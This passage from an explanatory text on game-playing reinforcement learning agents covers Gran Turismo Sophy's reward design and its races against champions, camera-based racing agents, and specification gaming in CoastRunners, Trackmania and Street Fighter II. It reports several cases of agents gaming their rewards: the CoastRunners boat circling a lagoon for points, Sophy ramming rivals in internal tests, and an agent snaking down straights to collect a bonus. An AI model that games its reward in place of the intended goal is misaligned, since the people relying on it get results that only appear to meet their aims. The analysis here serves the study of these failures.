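Giving the critic a map helps when, for example, two corners look almost the same on entry but one opens out and the other tightens. Suppose entering fast leads to a return of 60 in the first corner and 20 in the second. A critic with only the image might estimate 40 for both, and training would then push the policy towards the same speed in each. A critic with the map can tell the corners apart, so it gives the fast entry a high value in the first and a low value in the second, and training pushes the policy in opposite directions. To act on this difference, the policy has to learn to use something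 in the image that distinguishes the corners, such as a line of trees. As with the delayed Melee agent, the better-informed critic is needed only during training, so the finished agent can drive without the map.

Vasco and colleagues did five training runs in each of three Gran Turismo 7 settings and tested the fastest policy from each run over 100 laps.

| Track and car | Human players | Laps faster than the best human |
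|---|---|---|
| Monza, Ferrari 330 P4 | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo, Nismo 400R | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa, Alfa Romeo 4C | 144,308 | 100% |

The agent's lap times were close to those of a version of Sophy retrained for the same settings. In one chicane at Monza, it slowed only about a sixth as much as the fastest human and gained 0.24 seconds.

These results depend on the game pausing until each of the agent's actions arrived, an advantage no human had. The researchers added the pause because images took time to travel from the console to the agent. When the trained agent drove Monza in real time, the share of laps that beat the best human fell from 94.0% to 69.3%. When it also trained in real time, the share was 7.45%. The 69.3% figure is the fairer comparison with a person, and it is still a strong result.

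In other tests on Monza, the agent could not drive at all without the image. Shrinking the image, converting it to greyscale or removing the speed reading each made the agent slower. Replacing the critic's map with the image also hurt performance, and one of the five runs trained that way never learned to drive properly.

Vasco and colleagues then examined which pixels most affected the steering. On straights, these were distant features such as the horizon and the tree line, and in tight corners, the nearby kerbs. Human drivers similarly look far ahead on a straight and at the inside of a bend. The rear-view mirror also affected the steering, although there were no other cars to see in it. The researchers concluded that the agent was using the scenery behind it to work out where it was. An agent trained without the mirror was still faster than the best human.

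The agent recognises places by their appearance, so when Vasco and colleagues changed the time of day, which altered the light and clouds, it could not complete a lap of the track it had mastered. It also coped badly with more powerful cars, though better with slower ones. The researchers had not trained it for either change, and they suggest training on more tracks, cars and altered images.

A single image also doesn't show what the car has just passed, which matters more when other cars block the view. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), Lee, Seno and colleagues gave the policy a memory, and gave the critic the positions of nearby cars as well as the map. Their agent started last against 19 built-in drivers and won by larger margins than a human champion did in separate runs of the same races.

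## Gran Turismo Sophy against champion drivers: passing, collisions and sportsmanship

On 2 July 2021, four copies of Gran Turismo Sophy raced four leading Japanese drivers at Polyphony Digital's headquarters. According to Gran Turismo's official timeline, Sophy set the best lap time in all three races and won two of them. It still lost the event by 70 points to 86.

A team could win a race and still be outscored, because each team added up the points of all four of its cars. Places from first to eighth earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. For example, a team that finished first, sixth, seventh and eighth scored only 16 points to its opponents' 23. To win the event, Sophy had to get several cars past the human drivers and keep them ahead, without being penalized for hitting them.

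Wurman and colleagues divide racing into four skills: control of the car, tactics, etiquette and strategy. The time trials had tested only the first.

### Why the agent followed a fast rival

The progress reward from the time trials was not enough to make the agent win races. When the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a serious collision.

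Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose both cars travel at 60 metres a second, and the agent could go 1 metre a second faster if it got past. At ten decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.9896, the extra progress is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.9896) ≈ 9.6

A crash that stops the car for five seconds loses the agent about 235 in progress, so it should try to pass only if its risk of crashing is below about 4%.

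The researchers added a reward for gaining ground on other cars. Let dᵢ be the distance along the track from the agent to rival i at the previous step, positive if the rival is ahead, and let dᵢ′ be the same distance now. The passing reward is

r_pass = Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ′), summed over nearby rivals

A rival counts as nearby if it is at most 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, either now or at the previous step. If a rival goes from 3 metres ahead to 2 metres behind, the agent receives a reward of 5. The agent also receives a reward for each metre it closes before the pass, so it does not have to complete a pass by luck before it can learn that passing is rewarded.

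Lee and colleagues used the same term in their 2025 racing agent and gave it three times the weight of ordinary progress. With that weight, the pass in the example would earn the agent about 35. The crash would lose it about 355, because the rival would also pull 40 metres clear. The agent could then accept a crash risk of up to about 9%.

The passing reward gives the agent points for gaining ground on a rival and takes away the same number when the rival gains ground on it. Without this penalty, the agent could repeatedly drop back 10 metres and catch up, collecting 10 points each time. The penalty cancels that gain and also gives a leading agent a reason to defend its place.

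Wurman and colleagues tested the passing reward in four-against-four races between agents. The teams share 39 points per race, so an even split is 19.5. The full method scored 19.7 on average against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, and a version trained without the passing reward scored 14.9.

### Contact without a verdict

The passing reward is the same whether Sophy gains ground with a clean pass or by knocking a rival off the road. *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026), a retrospective by Sony AI, the research company that developed the agent, reports that internal tests a week before the July event showed Sophy crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively. Polyphony Digital's testers warned that officials would disqualify it. The team changed the reward and trained new agents within the week.

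Racing rules tolerate a small amount of accidental contact, so a simple ban on contact would not match them. Human officials called stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, to penalise. They consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars. The game then forces a penalised car to slow to 100 kilometres an hour in certain zones of the track until it has served its time penalty.

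The agent had no steward's rulings to learn from, and the game recorded that two cars had touched but not which driver was at fault. Wurman and colleagues tried several rules for assigning blame based on the circumstances of each collision. Their attempts to model blame more accurately produced agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive.

A likely reason is that a rule that penalizes the agent only for collisions it is blamed for leaves other collisions unpenalized. If the rule gives the agent the right to a corner, the agent has no reason to yield to a human who turns in anyway. A steward may still expect a driver to avoid an easily foreseeable accident.

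For the final races, the researchers penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards were likely to punish. Write cᵢ = 1 if the agent is touching rival i and 0 if not, fᵢ = 1 if that rival is in front, and v and vᵢ for the two cars' velocities. The first two penalties are

r_collision = −max cᵢ, taken over all rivals

r_rear-end = −Σ cᵢ fᵢ |v − vᵢ|², summed over all rivals

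The first penalty is a flat −1 for any contact. The second applies when the agent hits a car from behind, which is one of the most common ways to make another driver lose control. It grows with the square of the difference in speed, so before weighting it is 36 for a difference of 6 metres a second and 144 for a difference of 12.

At the very fast Sarthe track, these two penalties were not enough. Raising the flat penalty made the agent timid, so the researchers added a third one for Sarthe only:

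r_unsporting = −max uᵢ, taken over all rivals

Here uᵢ is 1 if the agent runs into the back or side of a rival on a straight. It is also 1 if the two collide in a curve, unless the rival hit the agent from behind. This brings back a simple rule about blame, but the agent still receives the flat penalty for collisions that are not its fault under that rule.

The weights published for the 2025 agent set the penalty for any contact at 6 plus half the square of the speed difference. A bump at a speed difference of 6 metres a second therefore lost the agent 6 + 18 = 24, as much as it earned from 24 metres of progress. But a shove that moved a rival from 5 metres ahead to 20 metres behind would earn 3 for each of the 25 metres gained, or 75. A clean pass would earn the same 75 with no penalty, so the agent should prefer one when it is available. When it is not, the penalties discourage contact,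 but a shove can still earn more than it loses.

To measure the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained agents without some or all of them. Each agent raced copies of the October Sophy in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe, and the researchers plotted its team score against its number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards considered all the altered versions much too unsporting.

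The comparison shows that the penalties changed the agents' behaviour. But an agent drove every car in those races, and collision counts don't show whether a steward would have blamed the agent, so the researchers still needed people to judge the driving.

### Opponents that brake early

Training Sophy only against copies of itself did not prepare it for people, who are less precise. Suppose two cars approach a corner 3 metres apart at 60 metres a second, and both slow by 20 metres a second every second under full braking. A copy of Sophy brakes where Sophy expects it to, but a human might brake a little earlier. If Sophy starts braking 0.3 seconds after the human, it stays 6 metres a second faster than the car in front and hits it about 0.65 seconds after the human began to brake.

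The agent needed opponents that sometimes braked early in order to learn to leave room for it. Wurman and colleagues therefore used a mixed population of selected agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers, much as the Blade & Soul researchers had used a shared pool.

The mix of training opponents affected how the agents raced. An agent trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, possibly because slow cars gave it many chances to force its way past. Another, trained against an aggressive opponent, became less competitive. The built-in drivers are slow everywhere, which makes them easier to predict than the early-braking human in the example, who is fast but occasionally imprecise. Earlier agents in the mix may have supplied some of that imprecision.

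### Staging the rare moments

Some skills are hard to practise because the chance to use them seldom comes up. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows close behind another car on a long straight, gains speed because the air resistance is lower there, and pulls out to pass. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all. Practice also depends on how the other driver behaves. If the car in front always keeps to the right in training, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left.

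Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem. They worked with a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver to pick a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and started many training runs from random variations of those situations. At Sarthe, these were the eight-car start, the slipstream pass and the last chicane in light traffic. In the slipstream runs, simple controllers steered some opponents along set paths, including down the left side, so the agent had to learn to pass on either side.

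The agent also practised on the whole track, alone or with one, two, three or seven opponents nearby. When it lost control of the car during a test, the researchers started new practice runs from the situation shortly before the mistake.

All these exercises continued throughout training, but the agent kept forgetting skills it had learned. Each update used a batch of 1,024 entries drawn from the stored experience. If slipstream practice makes up 5% of the store, a random batch contains about 51 slipstream entries on average but can easily contain 37 or 65. The researchers found that this variation often made the agent unlearn a skill from one round of training to the next, so they divided the store into eight to ten tables, each for a different kind of practice, and drew a fixed share of every batch from each table.

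In the four-against-four test, the agent scored 19.7 points with the full method, 18.6 without the slipstream exercises, and 16.7 without those exercises and with only one table. Leaving out the opponents on set paths lowered the score only slightly, to 19.4, but the test may understate their value because the other cars were agents and may not have tried to block a pass as a human would.

Even with separate tables, ability still varied between saved versions, and one might be slightly better at the slipstream pass but slightly worse at the chicane than the one before it. The researchers saved thousands of versions, filtered them by lap time and collisions, and tested the remaining ones on a set of exercises. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, held a tournament among the best, and sent the finalists to race Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final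 choice.

The team failed to write etiquette fully into the reward, and instead used human judgement of it at the end to select which version would race. The car therefore ran one hand-picked version out of thousands, so its behaviour does not show what a typical training run would produce.

### The rematch in October

The July event had exposed Sophy's weaknesses at Sarthe, where the cars raced close together at very high speed. In the 111 days before the rematch against the same drivers, the team improved the training, enlarged the network, adjusted some inputs and rewards, and chose better opponents for the training population. Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52.

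| Race | Sophy's places | Sophy's points | Humans' places | Humans' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 27 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| Maggiore | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 27 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| Sarthe (double) | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 × (10 + 8 + 4 + 3) = 50 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 2 × (6 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 28 |
| Total | | 104 | | 52 |

Sophy's 52-point margin came partly from the starting grid. The two teams took alternate places according to their best qualifying time, and Sophy's cars started first, third, fifth and seventh. If no car had changed position in any race, Sophy would have won 88 to 68. Position changes during the races added the other 32 points.

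Speed and tactics are hard to separate in this result. At Sarthe, the Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver in the opening chicane, slid off the road and dropped to last, but still won the race. In the July time trials, Sophy had been 1.8 seconds a lap faster than Igor Fraga on this track. That advantage would add up to almost 13 seconds over seven laps, enough to recover from a bad mistake.

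Sophy lost in July even though it already had the fastest laps, which suggests that better racing skill accounted for much of its later improvement. The larger network may also have made it faster, and the team changed too many things at once to credit any one of them.

Sophy also changed its line to pass opponents. At a corner at Maggiore in the July event, two Sophy cars overtook two humans who were protecting the inside. The Sophy cars took different lines, and neither was the line the agent followed when it had the corner to itself. In a hundred later races between two versions of Sophy, passes happened all around Sarthe, though slipstream passes on the straights were the most common.

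At Sarthe, eight Sophy cars could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but a field that included humans was always chaotic. The researchers therefore used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race, but the lead car still crashed. In an informal rematch straight afterwards, they used the starting policy for the whole race and got similar results.

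### Four drivers, two penalties and weak strategy

Pandemic travel restrictions limited the human team to players in Japan, so the team, though very strong, was not made up of the four best players in the world. Takuma Miyazono had won three Gran Turismo titles in 2020, Tomoaki Yamanaka had won the Manufacturer Series, and Ryota Kokubun had won a round of the 2019 Nations Cup. Shotaro Ryu's best listed result was second place in a national youth championship.

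Three races are also a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck alone. If all eight cars had been equally good and starting places had not mattered, Sophy would have taken first and second in all three races in about one in a hundred such events. Individual finishing places are a much less reliable guide to skill. Miyazono, who had the best record of the four humans, finished last in two of the October races.

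Sophy's etiquette was about as good as its opponents'. At Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Sony AI quotes Wurman calling it "a good sport", and Miyazono said in a testimonial that he had forgotten he was racing an AI. Both comments are consistent with a driver that follows human standards of contact but sometimes causes accidents. Engadget's *Sony's Sophy racing AI beats Gran Turismo's top talent* describes a race in which one Sophy car misjudged a pass and drove head-on into a wall.

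The agent had exact data on the cars behind it, which probably helped it defend its place. Wurman and colleagues note that it did not deliberately use human drivers' blind spots, because all its training opponents had full visibility and it never learned that a driver might not notice it. Training against opponents with limited vision could teach it to use blind spots.

The weaknesses the researchers identified were strategic. Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the other driver enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back. It also fought hard to overtake opponents who were about to serve a penalty, when a human might have waited for them to slow down.

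The discount factor may help to explain the first mistake. Suppose a pass is worth 20, and the rival takes the place back five seconds later. Waiting those five seconds would allow a pass that the rival could not answer:

Pass now and lose the place again: 20 − (0.59 × 20) ≈ 8

Wait and keep the place: 0.59 × 20 ≈ 12

Without discounting, the values would be 0 and 20, a 20-point advantage for waiting. Discounting reduces the agent's advantage from waiting to 4 points, so a moderate risk that the second chance never comes would be enough to favour the early pass.

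The second mistake may have a simpler cause, since the agent's listed inputs cover the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars but not their pending penalties. If it had no information about those penalties, more practice could not have taught it to wait.

Neither mistake prevented Sophy from winning in races of seven laps or fewer. Strategy matters more in longer races, where drivers must also manage their tyres and fuel. Sophy showed some ability to do this in a later exhibition race, according to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*. Patrick MacAlpine, a Sony AI researcher, called this an important step towards longer races but said several research problems remained.

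### Racing from the camera

The 2025 agent that Lee and colleagues built for Gran Turismo 7 drove without exact data on other cars. Like the earlier camera agent, it used a 64 × 64-pixel image and on-board sensor readings. The researchers blanked out the mirror and switched off the on-screen map. During training, the critic also received data on up to seven cars ahead and seven behind.

The policy needed its memory, partly because a single picture cannot show how fast another car is moving. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the agent could not overtake any cars. An agent whose critic lacked the extra data failed to win most of its races.

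The agent trained alone and against groups of up to 19 of the game's built-in drivers. To vary these opponents, the researchers raised or lowered each car's engine power and weight by up to 25%. They then tested the agent in four-lap races in which it started last in a field of 20. For comparison, three others drove the same race three times on each track: Mikail Hizal, who won Gran Turismo world titles in 2019 and 2020; an expert who regularly placed in the top 3–5% of online time trials; and a version of Sophy that had also trained only against built-in drivers.

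| Track | Winning margin of the camera agent |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | Larger than both humans' and Sophy's |
| Spa | Larger than both humans', about equal to Sophy's |
| Sarthe | Larger than the expert's and than most of Hizal's |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the camera helped at Tokyo, where walls line a narrow road. Sophy represents each rival car as a point and cannot tell which way the car is facing, while a camera image shows the whole car and the gap beside it.

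At Sarthe, the camera agent spent more time in contact with other cars than Hizal did, and most of the collisions happened at the first corner. In the 2021 experiments, training only against built-in drivers made an agent too aggressive, and that may have contributed here. It can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Sophy with exact data on nearby cars had trained against the same drivers and spent less time in contact than the camera agent. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to that data.

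Hizal and the agent each raced a scripted driver rather than each other, and the agent had trained against that driver for 20,000 rounds. The researchers picked the best saved version of the agent from each training run and tested it in 500 races. Hizal's record comes from three attempts, with a restart if he spun. The game paused until the agent acted, as it had for the earlier camera agent. The results show that a camera and a memory are enough to get through heavy traffic. Lee and colleagues leave races against top humans, other cars and changing weather to future work.

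### From champion to commercial opponent

Most players would lose to the agent that beat Miyazono's team, so for Sophy's first public release in February 2023, Sony changed the race conditions more than the basic approach behind the agent. In the Race Together mode of Gran Turismo 7, a player faced four Sophy cars at beginner, intermediate or expert level. The player had the faster car at all three levels, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023), and raced Sophy in an equal car only in a separate one-against-one mode.

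A faster car lets a weaker driver compete with an agent that still brakes and corners well. The player can learn from the agent's racing lines and does not have to watch it make deliberate mistakes. Sony and Polyphony Digital play-tested many versions before settling on this one. The network also had to fit on the PlayStation 5 and run in real time, whereas the 2021 agent ran on a separate computer.

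Race Together offered four combinations of car and track, and lasted only until the end of March. Adding more cars was difficult because Sophy's skill didn't transfer well from one car to another. In GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next*, Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said that the single-car version "didn't actually do a good job" in any other car.

The developers gave the network information about each car as an extra input and looked for the properties that mattered. The drivetrain, which determines which wheels the engine drives, was among the most important, while a car's dry weight did little to predict how it would behave in a race. The agent also drove better when a separate part of the network processed the fixed facts about the car, so that the agent could first learn what all races have in common.

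| Version | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Race Together | February 2023 | Four combinations of car and track, for a limited time |
| 2.0 | November 2023 | A permanent place in the game, with over 340 cars on nine tracks |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Races that players can set up themselves, on 19 tracks |
| 3.0 | December 2025 | Use in all 50 races of a paid expansion |

Sony AI said at the launch of version 2.0 that it covered 95% of the models that players could drive, and the number of cars has since grown to well over 500. This range is far broader than the 2021 agent's, but it came from training on many cars, so it does not show that Sophy can master a new type of car without practice.

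Sony AI says version 2.1 let players tune Sophy's cars and set their rates of tyre wear and fuel use. The team also adjusted the agent's sportsmanship and "temperament" to make races livelier for players of different abilities. A commercial opponent has to challenge players without ruining their race, and that balance may differ from the one stewards would choose for a championship.

Another method, Residual-MPPI, adjusts a trained Sophy without retraining its network. It adds a planner that changes the agent's actions to suit a new request, such as driving more cautiously. Sony AI reports that Residual-MPPI needs as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for the method it was tested against.

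Sophy 3.0 appears in every race of the expansion, including 24-hour events, according to PlayStation.Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*. Tyre and fuel strategy can matter far more in those races than in the 2021 exhibitions, but an ordinary player's struggle to beat Sophy in one doesn't show how its strategy compares with a champion's. PlayStation.Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts* (2026) lists new tracks, cars and a family mode for the game's next update, due in October and December 2026, but mentions no new version of Sophy.

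Opinions of Sophy's driving have been favourable, though not quite in the terms its developers used. In *Game review*, O'Carroll listed among the expansion's good points that Sophy was "challenging, aggressive and vindictive. Just like a human!"

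## High scores from flaws in the reward or the game: CoastRunners, Trackmania and Street Fighter II

Sophy's developers corrected its reward several times because the agent earned it in ways they did not want, such as following a rival instead of passing. Other agents outscore people while failing at the task altogether. People tend to call any surprising shortcut an exploit, so the word covers three different problems. The designers may have rewarded something other than their goal, the game may have a bug that helps the agent reach the goal, or the opponent may be so weak that a poor strategy wins. A bug may not need fixing, depending on what the agent is for.

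### A boat race that the agent never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), written by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on that score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

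The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI does not report how many people played or how good they were, so the 20% is only a rough guide. But the agent's score was also higher than anyone can get by completing the course in the usual way.

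This is the standard example of specification gaming. The learning itself worked. A better algorithm would probably have found the lagoon sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows why circling can be the better choice. The game is divided into ten-second steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and each target is worth 1. A boat on the course hits two targets per step and finishes after 12 steps. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three per step and can continue indefinitely.

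Racing: 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹) ≈ 14.4

Circling: 3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 30

Suppose the designers add a bonus B for finishing, which arrives one step after the last targets. The bonus is worth 0.9¹² × B, or about 0.28B, at the start of the race, so racing becomes the better choice only if B is above 55, which is more than twice the value of all 24 targets on the course.

Making the agent look further ahead would make the problem worse, because targets keep appearing in the lagoon after the race would have ended. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 300 and the bonus would have to exceed 310. A time limit works better. If the game stops after two minutes and rewards are not discounted, circling earns 36 and racing earns 24, so any bonus above 12 makes racing the better choice.

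DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward and explains that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designers give each situation s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and the agent earns the change in that number at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

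γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the run starts and ends, so a boat cannot increase it by going round in circles.

This would not have been enough to repair CoastRunners, though. According to OpenAI, the game's score came entirely from hitting targets, with no reward for finishing. Making the targets harmless would have left the agent with nothing to aim for, so the designers would still have had to write a reward for the race itself.

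OpenAI suggests three ways to rely less on a hand-written reward. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate the agent's attempts or share the controls with it, and OpenAI thinks a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games, infer that the point of a race is usually to finish it, and apply that to a game with a misleading score.

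All of these methods have drawbacks. Imitation copies people's mistakes and does not reward the agent for driving better than they do. Feedback takes people's time and helps only with faults they can recognise. Anyone can see that a boat going in circles is not racing, but Wurman and colleagues needed stewards and test drivers to judge Sophy's collisions. OpenAI describes two risks of inferring a reward from other games. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat it as a minor fault, even where the stakes are much higher. A neural network that estimates the reward may also give high values to some situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and training would push the agent towards them.

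### Trackmania, where a bug can be part of the skill

In Trackmania, a series of driving games by the studio Nadeo, players try to pass through a set of checkpoints and reach the finish as fast as possible. Some have spent years taking hundredths of a second off a single record. Linesight, a project that trains agents to play Trackmania Nations Forever (2008), claims to have beaten ten of twelve prestigious world records on the game's official tracks. The project classes its runs as tool-assisted and forbids users to submit them to the official leaderboards, so its times do not count as records.

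The agent sees the game as a greyscale image of 160 × 120 pixels and earns reward for distance travelled along a reference path, according to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of Trackmania agents up to early 2024. *IQN architecture*, from the documentation of a related version of the code, adds that the agent also receives numerical readings and chooses from about 12 combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. It learns through a form of Q-learning that, like Sophy's critic, predicts a range of possible returns for each action.

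Linesight handles future reward differently from the agents in earlier sections. *Main Objects* explains that each prediction covers the reward over the next seven seconds, with no discounting inside that period and nothing counted after it. Sophy's discounting roughly halves the value of a metre gained near the end of that period, which Linesight's agent counts in full. The drawback is that the agent treats a manoeuvre as a pure loss if it loses ground now and regains it only after eight seconds.

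The project's usual test track is ESL-Hockolicious, a one-minute map from 2008 with many jumps and turns. In Linesight's *Getting started*, a typical agent takes 300,000 steps to learn to press forward at the start and 500,000 to finish for the first time. After three to five million steps, it finishes in the low 54 seconds, and progress slows. During training, it chooses a random action 3% of the time, which is how it finds improvements. Hall of Dreams reports a best time of 54.06 seconds after eighty hours with the game running at nine times normal speed, or about a month of continuous play. That time would have tied for 20th place among human times set without shortcuts.

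The agent's most discussed record came from a new route on A02, a track that many thousands of people had tried to perfect. In *AI*, an essay about Linesight's video, Dakota Marshall says that the agent drove more precisely than people and also found a faster route, beating a record that had stood for six years.

#### How much of a record belongs to the agent

The history of Trackmania's first track, A01, is better documented. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* describes an agent that Yosh built. He makes videos about training agents to play the game.

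| Time on A01 (s) | How it was achieved |
|---|---|
| 23.79 | Human record, set by Eddie, which stood for two years |
| 23.75 | Yosh's agent alone |
| 23.72 | The agent with a helper that set the best drift angle |
| 23.64 | Separate training on each section, a brute-force search and a bump in the road |
| 23.78 | Human record, set by Rollin in August 2025 |

The agent could change its inputs only 20 times a second, too few to hit the best drift angle, so Yosh wrote the helper to do it. The last improvement came from a seam where two pieces of road do not quite line up. A car that hits it correctly pops up just enough to start the downhill jump earlier and carries more speed. Dexerto reports that the seam was found in a brute-force search for oddities that the agent had not learned to use, although it also calls the seam the AI's discovery. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts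 for 0.04 seconds of the 0.15-second improvement on Eddie's time.

Dexerto adds that even tool-assisted runs had struggled to match 23.64 seconds. That cannot be true of tool-assisted runs in general, because Yoshtm's video *AI learns to exploit a glitch in Trackmania* credits two players with a tool-assisted run of A01 in 17.61 seconds. The video is about the "noseboost", a glitch that makers of such runs discovered in 2021. Yoshtm trained an agent specifically to perform it, so in this case using the bug was the goal.

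#### Teaching a trick without making it the goal

Agents do not find every trick by trial and error. In Trackmania, the neo-slide keeps a car's momentum through a slow corner. The driver steers fully, stops steering for a split second, then steers again while braking. Hall of Dreams points out that a bad neo-slide is worse than none, so an agent that stumbles on a poor version learns to avoid the trick.

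Yosh got round this by giving the agent a bonus for every neo-slide, whether or not it helped, until the agent had mastered the move. While the bonus lasted, the agent snaked from side to side down the straights to collect it, as The Autopian describes. This was specification gaming again, but harmless because it was temporary. After Yosh removed the bonus, the agent gradually stopped sliding except where it gained time.

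The method is not reliable. *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)*, a report on experiments with the related Linesight code, found that small bonuses for two kinds of slide did not help on A01. It recommends leaving the bonuses out to get the best time.

A very fast agent can also miss an obvious shortcut. Yosh called an earlier agent unbeatable because he could not beat it on any of its three maps. Other players quickly found shortcuts on all three, since the maps had no checkpoints between start and finish. Without using a shortcut, the commentator Wirtual then beat the agent's time of 29.00 seconds on the simplest map by 0.02 seconds, after more than ten hours of attempts.

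#### Why record-setters want the bugs

Human record-setters look for the same flaws. According to PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line*, players had theorised about one Trackmania skip for over a decade before anyone managed it, and most thought it was impossible. TASVideos hosts a tool-assisted run of the racing game F-Zero X whose maker aimed to use every known glitch and redid parts of the run 61,745 times. The clock measures only how fast someone gets through the game as it exists. Any player can use the same bug, and finding or performing it may take great skill. Marshall describes new discoveries as some of the most exciting events in speedrunning, and worries that agents will take them away from people.

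The same players have strict rules about other advantages. PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* reports an investigation into records that drivers had set with the game slowed down, sometimes to between 40% and 80% of normal speed. The community treated this as cheating. Unlike a badly joined piece of road, which is part of the track for everyone, slowing the game gives one player more time to react.

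Whether an exploit is a fault therefore depends on what the agent is for. The seam on A01 is part of the fastest run in a record attempt, but an agent meant to learn how cars behave would learn something false from it. Gran Turismo's developers penalised their agents for cutting corners because racing rules forbid it, while a Trackmania driver who leaves the road and still passes every checkpoint has a valid time. A studio testing a new track would want an agent that finds as many such flaws as possible.

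### Beating Street Fighter II's scripted fighter

An agent may learn very little from a flawed opponent, even when the reward matches the goal exactly. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) came across this in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* while studying how often agents should choose a new action. Most agents choose one at a fixed interval, such as every eighth frame, and repeat it in between. The researchers tested whether an agent would do better if it also chose how long to continue each action, so that it could react quickly at close range and make fewer decisions elsewhere.

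The experiments used Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames a second. The agents played Ryu from screen images and trained against the game's built-in Ryu. Their reward depended on damage dealt, damage taken and the result. They could perform special moves as single actions, while a person has to enter a sequence of inputs. Some agents used a fixed interval, some used a random one, and some chose it with a separate output of the policy network.

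After training, each agent played 100 games against the built-in Ryu and 20 against each of eleven characters it had never faced. The last column below gives the average across those eleven characters.

| Frames per decision | Wins against Ryu | Wins against unfamiliar characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed: 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed: 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed: 60 | 100% | 10% |
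| Random: 4–8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random: 4–16 | 80% | 33% |
| Chosen: 4–8 | 77% | 22% |
| Chosen: 4–16 | 83% | 25% |
| Chosen: 4–16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

An agent that made one decision a second won every game against Ryu. Humans react about four times as fast, so quick reflexes don't explain these wins. The agents that could choose their own timing mostly chose long durations, regardless of their distance from the opponent or their remaining health.

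Nguyen and colleagues found that the agent that chose between 4 and 16 frames kept repeating the same actions and relied overwhelmingly on one combination move. When they continued its training against a new character, it switched to a different move but still favored only one. The built-in fighters are scripted and do not adapt, so an agent only needs to find one move they handle badly and repeat it. The 2017 Melee agent that lured its scripted opponent off the stage had found the same kind of weakness.

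The researchers argue that long durations make such a strategy easier to find, because the agent has fewer decisions to get right and can more easily tell which one earned the reward. The set-up may also have favoured agents with long durations, because every agent had a discount factor of 0.94 and trained for 10 million steps. If each step was one decision, as is usual, a reward about 11 decisions away counted for half its value. That is 0.75 seconds away for an agent that decides every 4 frames and 11 seconds for one that decides every 60. The slower agent would also have trained on 116 days of play, and the faster one on less than eight.

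The 100% win rate is statistically solid, since 100 wins in 100 games give a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%. But it measures only how often the agent beats one scripted fighter, and the last column shows that it may not predict results against other characters. The agent with random intervals of 4 to 16 frames won only 80% of its games against Ryu but did best against unfamiliar characters, perhaps because random timing kept it from depending on one exact rhythm. Nguyen and colleagues caution that 20 games per opponent give only an impression.

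Some of the unfamiliar characters are also harder opponents, which may explain part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because an agent trained from scratch against any one of these characters could also reach a 100% win rate. Ken is one of the easier opponents, and his moves closely resemble Ryu's, but the agent that beat Ryu in 83% of games beat Ken in 10%, and in 5% after two million more steps of training against him. The agent with a fixed interval of 4 frames beat Ken in 85% of games without any extra training. How well an agent did against a new character seems to have depended on which weakness it had learned to exploit.

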